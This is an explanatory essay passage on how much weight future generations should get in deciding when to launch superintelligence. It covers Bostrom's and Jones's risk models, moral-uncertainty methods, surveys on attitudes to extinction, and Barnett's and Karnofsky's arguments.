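Shulman and Thornley prefer an argument based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to one based on future generations, partly because the latter would justify excessive policies that voters would not put up with for long. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad might build sealed underground colonies, cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, or regulate technology so cautiously that people alive now missed out on cures. Shulman and Thornley think that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by nearly as much and would be much easier to get governments to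 adopt.

### Spending money to save time

Someone who counts only the living can therefore want both an early launch and heavy spending on safety. A year of safety spending reduces consumption, but a year of delay means more people die, and people in rich countries value a year of life at several times what they consume in it. If money and time can both make a launch safer, the living should be much more willing to spend money than to wait.

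The hope of better medicine makes a launch worth some risk, but it also gives people more to lose if the launch goes wrong. Jones leaves this hope out of his baseline. Raising the value of life after AI from $10 million to $15 million increases the best level of safety spending from 15.8 to 20.2 per cent of GDP.

In the main example from Bostrom's basic model, spending can bring the best launch date forward. If extra money could quickly remove a fifth of the risk, a launch today would carry a 40 per cent risk instead of 50, and the best wait for people now alive would fall from 8.8 years to 4.4. At today's death rate, about 280 million people would die in those 4.4 years. If future people count and the background hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait shortens by the same amount, but only from 64 years to 59.

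Spending might instead speed up research, with no immediate drop in risk. In the same example, doubling the speed of research would hardly change the best date for the living but would make the launch much safer. Some safety work, such as watching how a system behaves over several years, may take time however much is spent. The more of the work is like this, the harder it is for the living to avoid choosing between a safer launch and an earlier one.

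## Giving future people partial weight

One of Bostrom's readers objected to counting only existing people, based on footnote 21 of Bostrom's paper. Bostrom explains there that the launch risk can also stand for the share of humanity that dies on average. If only the living count, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 97 per cent of people. The same is true in Jones's model.

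The reader compared a gamble with a cull. In the gamble, a launch has a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives everyone 1,400 years of life. In the cull, somebody kills 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can have the 1,400 years. The cull would leave about 250 million survivors, who could have descendants, while the gamble would probably leave nobody. Anyone who cares even slightly about future people should therefore think the gamble worse. Since the cull is plainly horrible, the reader concluded that the gamble must be too.

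The reader also tried to remove other differences between the deals. Choosing the victims of the cull at random would make it fairer, and taking whole groups of relatives and friends together would leave few survivors bereaved. The same argument applies at lower risks, such as the 32 per cent at which the living would do best to launch in the main example.

Bostrom answered that killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the consequences are equally bad. He added that a random draw gives everyone the same chance but leads to very unequal lives, which matters to people who care about equality of outcomes.

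His first answer defeats the last step of the argument. Much of the horror of the cull comes from the killing, so it doesn't automatically carry over to a gamble in which nobody means to kill anyone. This answer applies better to a government deciding whether to permit a launch than to the company that carries it out. But the comparison between the deals doesn't depend on anyone doing the killing. Suppose one disease had a 97 per cent chance of wiping out humanity and another was certain to kill 97 per cent of people. Most people who care about the future would surely rather face the second.

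Given the point about inequality, "even slightly" is too strong. Someone with a very faint concern for future people might still prefer the gamble because everyone would share the same fate. That preference becomes harder to maintain as the concern grows. Suppose humanity's future is worth a tenth as much as the long lives of everyone now alive, or 140 years per living person. The gamble would then be worse than the cull by 136 years per person, more than three times the 42 years that each person could expect from either deal. At a risk of 32 per cent, the gamble would be worse by 45 years per person, and each person could expect 952 years from either deal.

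### Adding the two counts together

To find the best launch date for someone who gives future people some weight, we can add the two earlier calculations together. Let E(t) be the average remaining life of people alive today if the launch comes after t years, as in Bostrom's basic model, and let P be the launch risk at that date. The total to maximise is

E(t) + V·e^(−μ·t)·(1 − P).

The second term is the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch, multiplied by V, the value of humanity's future in years of life per person alive today. V is 1,400 times w, the weight given to future people. When w is 1, all the people who might live after us together count for as much as 1,400 years of life for each of the 8.3 billion people alive now.

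The table applies this to the main example, with μ at 0.1 per cent a year. These are new calculations, not Bostrom's results.

| Future-people weight | Best wait | Launch risk at that date | Average remaining life of people alive today | Humanity's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 years | 32% | 774 years | 68% |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 29% | 772 years | 70% |
| 0.5 | 16 years | 22% | 744 years | 77% |
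| 1 | 23 years | 16% | 687 years | 82% |
| 10 | 55 years | 3% | 377 years | 92% |
| Very large | 64 years | 2% | 312 years | 92% |

Most of the increase in the wait comes between weights of 0.1 and 10. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 adds a year and a half, raising it from 0.1 to 10 adds 44 years, and raising it further adds at most nine more.

This is because the benefit of waiting shrinks much faster than the loss. Between years 15 and 55, each year of waiting shortens the average life expectancy of people alive today by 6 to 11 years. Over the same period, the yearly improvement in humanity's chance of survival drops from 1.1 percentage points to 0.05. In year 23 the improvement is 0.7 points. At a weight of 1, that is worth about 10 years of life per person, just enough to balance the loss to people alive today. Waiting until year 55 is justified only if the future is worth ten times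 as much.

Outside that range, one side has almost nothing left to gain. Near year 9, moving the date by a few months hardly affects the living, so a small weight on future people can shift the date only a little. By year 55, the launch risk is already down to 3 per cent, and even a huge weight can't justify many more years of work to reduce it further.

The risk threshold in this model is

P* = (m0 − m1 + w·k·μ)/(m0 + r + w·k·(μ + r)), where k = e^((m0 − μ)·t).

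When w is zero, this is the threshold for the living, and as w grows very large, it approaches the threshold for future generations. The factor k grows because today's people die during the wait while humanity's future remains at stake. It doubles about every 29 years, so a fixed weight on future people matters more later in a long wait.

With the more realistic death rates used earlier, weights of 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 give waits of about 17, 18, 25 and 46 years. A higher background hazard also narrows the range. At 1 per cent a year, a weight of 1 gives a wait of 14 years in the basic model, and no weight gives a wait of more than 22 years.

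At a weight of 1, a middle date still gives people alive today 89 per cent of the longest life expectancy any date could give them, and humanity 90 per cent of its best chance of survival.

### Where a partial weight could come from

The most direct way to reach a partial weight is to value each future life at a fraction of a present one, but the fraction has to be tiny. If humanity's future held a million years of life for each person alive today, counting it in full would mean a weight of about 714. Valuing future lives at a thousandth of present ones would reduce the weight to 0.7 and the best wait to 19 years. But if the future held a billion years per person, the same fraction would give a weight of 714 and a wait of more than 63 years. It is hard to see why anyone would choose exactly the fraction that produces a moderate answer.

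Discounting by time avoids this problem, because at a constant yearly rate even an endless future has a limited value. Suppose we give full value to the later years of people alive today but discount those of future people. At 1 per cent a year, a future with a stable population is worth about 100 years per living person, and the best wait is about 10 years. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth 1,000 years and the best wait is 19 years. At 0.01 per cent, the best wait is about 51 years.

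The discount rate is hard to defend. At 1 per cent a year, saving one life today counts for more than saving 20,000 lives in a thousand years, simply because it comes sooner. Some discounting is reasonable if it represents the chance that humanity won't last that long, but the background hazard term already covers that.

Discounting by generation may be easier to defend, since most people feel closer to their grandchildren than to remote descendants. If each generation counts half as much as the one before it, all later generations together count as much as the present one (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on), which gives a weight of 1 and a wait of 23 years. If each counts nine tenths as much, the weight is 9 and the wait is about 54 years. These figures assume every generation has the same total amount of life. Personal closeness explains why someone might favour their own family, but it is less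 clear why a government should treat strangers in the 25th century as less important than strangers in the 23rd.

A person may also be unsure whether the living-only count or the impersonal view is right. This differs from believing that future people matter a little. The unsure person may think it quite likely that future people matter as much as anyone else, and also quite likely that it would be no loss if they never existed.

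### When the larger stakes take over

People usually handle uncertainty about facts by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability. Some philosophers treat moral uncertainty the same way. They multiply the value each moral theory assigns to an option by their credence in that theory (how likely they think it is to be true), add the results, and choose the option with the highest total.

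In the main example, this leads to a late launch even for someone who is almost sure that only the living count. If the future holds a million years per person, a 10 per cent credence in the impersonal view reduces the weight from 714 to 71, and the best wait is 62 years. The best wait is still 51 years at a credence of 1 per cent, but falls to 19 years at one in a thousand. If the future holds a billion years per person, the best wait is more than 63 years even at a credence of one in a thousand.

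Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that this pattern is general. As the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected moral value increasingly favours whatever total utilitarianism and Critical Level views recommend, even for people who think those views are probably false. On a Critical Level view, a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above a certain level, so if future lives would fall below that level, their number would count against survival.

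This is arguably an objection to the method. A theory gains influence when it implies that more is at stake, even if the evidence for it is no better, and someone could always invent a theory with higher stakes still. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) discuss it in part of a chapter of *Moral Uncertainty*.

The method also needs a common scale for the two views. The calculation above assumes that a year of life for someone alive today is worth the same on both, so the impersonal view only adds future people to the total. A person could instead hold that each view has a fixed total amount of concern, divided among everyone it counts. Each person would then receive very little under the impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live, and the living-only count would have far more influence on the date.

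Another approach, variance voting, rescales each view's values so that every view has the same spread across the available options. No view can then dominate just because its stakes are higher. If someone finds the two views equally likely and the options are all the dates between years 9 and 64, the best wait is about 28 years. But the result depends on which dates are included. Adding dates centuries away would change each view's spread, and therefore the result, even though nobody would want to choose those dates.

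### A bargain between the two counts

The moral parliament that Bostrom mentions is another way to handle the uncertainty. Each theory gets seats in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and the delegates bargain. Bostrom does not say how many seats the delegates for existing people should have or what bargain they would strike.

Suppose two caucuses hold equal numbers of seats. One counts only the living and wants to launch superintelligence in 9 years, while the other counts future people and wants to wait 64. If they fail to agree, they toss a coin and the winner sets the date. The coin toss would give people alive today an average of 543 more years and humanity an 80 per cent chance of survival. Both caucuses can do better by agreeing on a date in between. A standard rule from bargaining theory picks the date that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the coin toss.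 Here that date is about 27 years away, which gives the living an average of 643 more years and humanity an 85 per cent chance of survival.

The size of the future affects the parliament's decision much less than it affects a decision that maximises expected moral value. The caucus for future people has the same number of votes whether the future holds a million years per person or a billion. If it had only a tenth of the seats, and a weighted draw replaced the coin toss, the same rule would give a date between 14 and 15 years away. Maximising expected moral value at the same 10 per cent credence gave a date 62 years away.

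The agreed date also depends on what would happen if the delegates failed to agree. If competing companies would then launch at once, even equal caucuses would settle on about 12 years. An immediate launch is a terrible outcome for the caucus that wants to wait until year 64, so it would accept a fairly early date to avoid one. It seems odd that companies' behaviour should affect how a person resolves their own moral uncertainty, although real negotiators would certainly have to take it into account.

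The delegates could also trade across issues. The caucus for future people might accept an earlier launch if the other side agreed to spend more on safety than the living would choose for their own sake. By Jones's figures, the living would already choose to spend a large share of national income. The caucus might also ask for shelters, which would cost the living little and would help survivors rebuild after a disaster. Such a bargain could be better for both sides than any compromise on the date alone.

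### What people say about extinction

Derek Parfit's thought experiment separates concern for the living from concern for the future. It compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was much greater than the difference between the first and second, because survivors could rebuild, but he expected most people to disagree.

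Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this on the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, using a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of people as the middle outcome. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked having no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or the one between 80 per cent dying and everyone dying. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

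Different groups read different versions. One version was about zebras, and another was about a catastrophe that left people unable to have children but killed nobody. The third included a reminder to think about the long-term consequences, and the last described the long and wonderful future humanity would have if it survived.

| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad, British sample | Found extinction uniquely bad, American sample |
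|---|---|---|
| Humans die, no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| Humans become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Humans die, reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humans die, wonderful future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

These answers put rough limits on the weight people give to the future. Someone who adds up losses would consider the deaths of the first 80 per cent of people worse than the deaths of the last 20 per cent plus the loss of the future only if they valued the future at less than 60 per cent of the lives of everyone now alive. Most people who read the plain version therefore answered as if the future-people weight were below 0.6, which in the main example means waiting less than 18 years. Most people who read about a wonderful future answered as if the weight were above 0.6, but their answers don't set an upper limit.

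The last version is closest to the choice about superintelligence, since people who want to launch it hope for that kind of future. But in that version, humanity was certain to flourish if it survived, which nobody can promise in reality.

A participant in the online debate over Bostrom's paper cited the plain version as evidence that people don't especially care about extinction. Schubert and colleagues are more cautious, because they think people focus on the victims and often don't consider the long term at all, so the answers may not reflect considered views. Participants who did better on a test of careful thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. So were people who worked on or strongly supported reducing existential risk. Of this group, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad without any prompt, though they may have taken up the cause because they already held that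 view.

Surveys about priorities also show that people are concerned about extinction, but only to a degree. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 63 per cent of an American sample agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when another American sample ranked eight public issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

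The median American in the first sample put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 per cent, and thought it would have to be 30 per cent to become the top priority. In a Chinese sample, the corresponding figures were 15 and 40 per cent. These thresholds seem too high even for someone who counts only the living, because a 5 per cent chance of losing everyone amounts to about 415 million expected deaths. The low ranking may therefore be weak evidence of how much people value future generations. Coleman and colleagues note that people might believe the risk can be reduced in principle but doubt that anyone knows how.

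The researchers also tried to change people's priorities. In one experiment, participants first considered a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but had no detectable effect on how they ranked extinction against other issues. In another, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by consequences, which didn't change their priorities either. Poor calculation does not seem to be why people put healthcare first.

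The median American in the first sample thought that the world should spend 11 per cent of its income on preventing extinction. This is less than the 15.8 per cent in Jones's baseline, where people care only about themselves, so it need not reflect strong concern for the future.

Other evidence concerns new lives in general. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked people to compare populations of different sizes and levels of welfare. They report that participants saw creating happy people as good rather than neutral, contrary to Narveson's slogan. But a reader objected that people asked about an extra happy person may be thinking of the parents, or of what that person would do for others. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether a new happy person makes the world better, the average answer was only slightly above the midpoint of the scale.

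### What people do with their money

Barnett trusts behaviour more than surveys. People spend far more on healthcare than on preventing extinction, they save little, and they are having fewer children. Governments run up debts that later generations must pay. He thinks all this shows that society cares mainly about people who are already alive. Bostrom partly agrees. He thinks governments' actions look more like helping their present citizens than giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

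Their critics answer that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste. One critic thinks governments neglect the distant future mostly because it is hard to predict, and that extinction is an exception because it would leave no future population to make predictions about. He is also confident that nearly all politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until death. If he is right, they do not hold the living-only view, but they could still give future people a weight well below 1.

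Saving and debt are poor evidence of how much people care about preventing extinction. Someone who expects later generations to be much richer may see no reason to save for them, yet still think it would be terrible if they never existed. Falling birth rates are also poor evidence, because a couple can decide against a third child for many reasons and still want humanity to continue.

Another critic pointed out that the same kind of evidence would count against Barnett's case for speed. Society spends very little on research to stop ageing, which suggests that people don't much want the 1,400 years either. Barnett replied that much of ordinary medicine treats the diseases of old age, and that people would pay large sums for a treatment that worked. The critic partly accepted this.

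Barnett and the critic also estimated how much extra existential risk people would accept to get advanced AI a year sooner. Barnett guessed closer to 1 per cent, and the critic closer to 0.1 per cent. If the whole risk is one of extinction, someone who counts only the living should accept about 0.77 per cent, so Barnett's figure leaves no room for giving weight to future people. Accepting only 0.1 per cent would imply giving them a weight of nearly 7. With that weight and realistic death rates, the best wait in the main example would be about 41 years instead of 17.

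A third participant thought that governments would accept no more than about 0.01 per cent. A low figure does not necessarily mean that people give the future a high weight, however. The critic who suggested 0.1 per cent said his figure mainly reflected that people care less about deaths in old age than about children growing up. On that reading, people value the new medicine at less than Bostrom's 1,400 years, and they would want to wait longer even if they gave future generations no weight.

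### Karnofsky's argument with himself

Karnofsky's *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good as “deaths prevented”* is a dialogue between the utilitarian and non-utilitarian sides of his own thinking.

The utilitarian argument uses the expected number of people. If humanity has a 1 per cent chance of reaching a total population of 10^18 over its whole history, the expected total is 10^16. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in 100 million would then save an expected 100 million lives, whereas a very successful donor might prevent 10,000 deaths today. On this view, anyone who prefers to prevent the 10,000 deaths is treating a person alive now as more than 10,000 times as important as a future one.

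His other side replies that being born is not a benefit to anyone, so there are no 100 million beneficiaries. The utilitarian side then tests whether extra people can be neutral. In world A, 5 billion future people have lives rated 8 out of 10. In world B, 5 billion have lives at 8.1, and another 5 billion have lives at 7. In world C, all 10 billion have lives at 8. If extra people are neutral, B seems better than A, because the first 5 billion are better off and the extra 5 billion make no difference. C seems better than B, because the worse-off half gain 1 point each and the others lose only 0.1. So C should be better than A, although they differ only in that C has twice as many people.

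Karnofsky's non-utilitarian side has no good answer to this, but it has its own counterexample. If extra lives always add value, a world of 10^18 people in terrible suffering could be better than a world of 10^18 flourishing people, as long as the first world also contained enough people whose lives were barely worth living. The non-utilitarian side feels outargued more than convinced, and sees no need to accept one strange theory to avoid another.

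It also suggests that extra lives might matter up to some point and less after that, which would put a ceiling on the future-people weight. With a ceiling of 1, the best wait in the main example would be 23 years whether humanity's future held a million years per person or a billion. A ceiling avoids having to choose exactly the right fraction, but once the future was large enough to reach it, another million happy years would add nothing. Utilitarians object that enough of any benefit should outweigh anything else.

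Karnofsky ends up between the two. If he had $1 billion to give away and these were the only arguments, he would spend a substantial part of it on reducing existential risk, but probably less than half. He also has a separate reason to work on AI, because he thinks the risk is large enough to matter without any unusual view about future people. He can divide money between the two sides of his argument, but a launch date can only be a compromise between them, and a launch that goes wrong leaves nothing for either side.

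### Whether popular opinion should decide

Surveys don't provide a stable weight for future people that we could use to calculate the best date. A few extra sentences about the future raised the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad from 23 to 77 per cent. Some first reactions are also hard to defend. Caviola and his colleagues found that people sometimes preferred to add new suffering people to an already miserable world because it raised the average welfare. Participants gave more weight to total welfare when the researchers asked them to reflect.

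Even a stable majority view could be wrong. Bostrom observes that voters and governments care relatively little about people in other countries. Few philosophers would conclude from this that foreigners matter less, and national debts are no better evidence that future people matter less. He adds that if a theory must match what governments do, the impersonal view fails even more badly than the view in his 2026 paper.

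Public opinion should count for more when the question is what a democratic government may do, which is partly why Shulman and Thornley prefer ordinary cost-benefit analysis to arguments that appeal to future generations. But they think the public's concern for those generations can change. They want people who care about the distant future to argue for it openly, and governments to pay for measures such as refuges once enough citizens are willing to fund them.

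Haggstrom believes most people would refuse the launch risk. If so, a government that treats voters' modest concern for future generations as a reason to hurry should give equal respect to their refusal.
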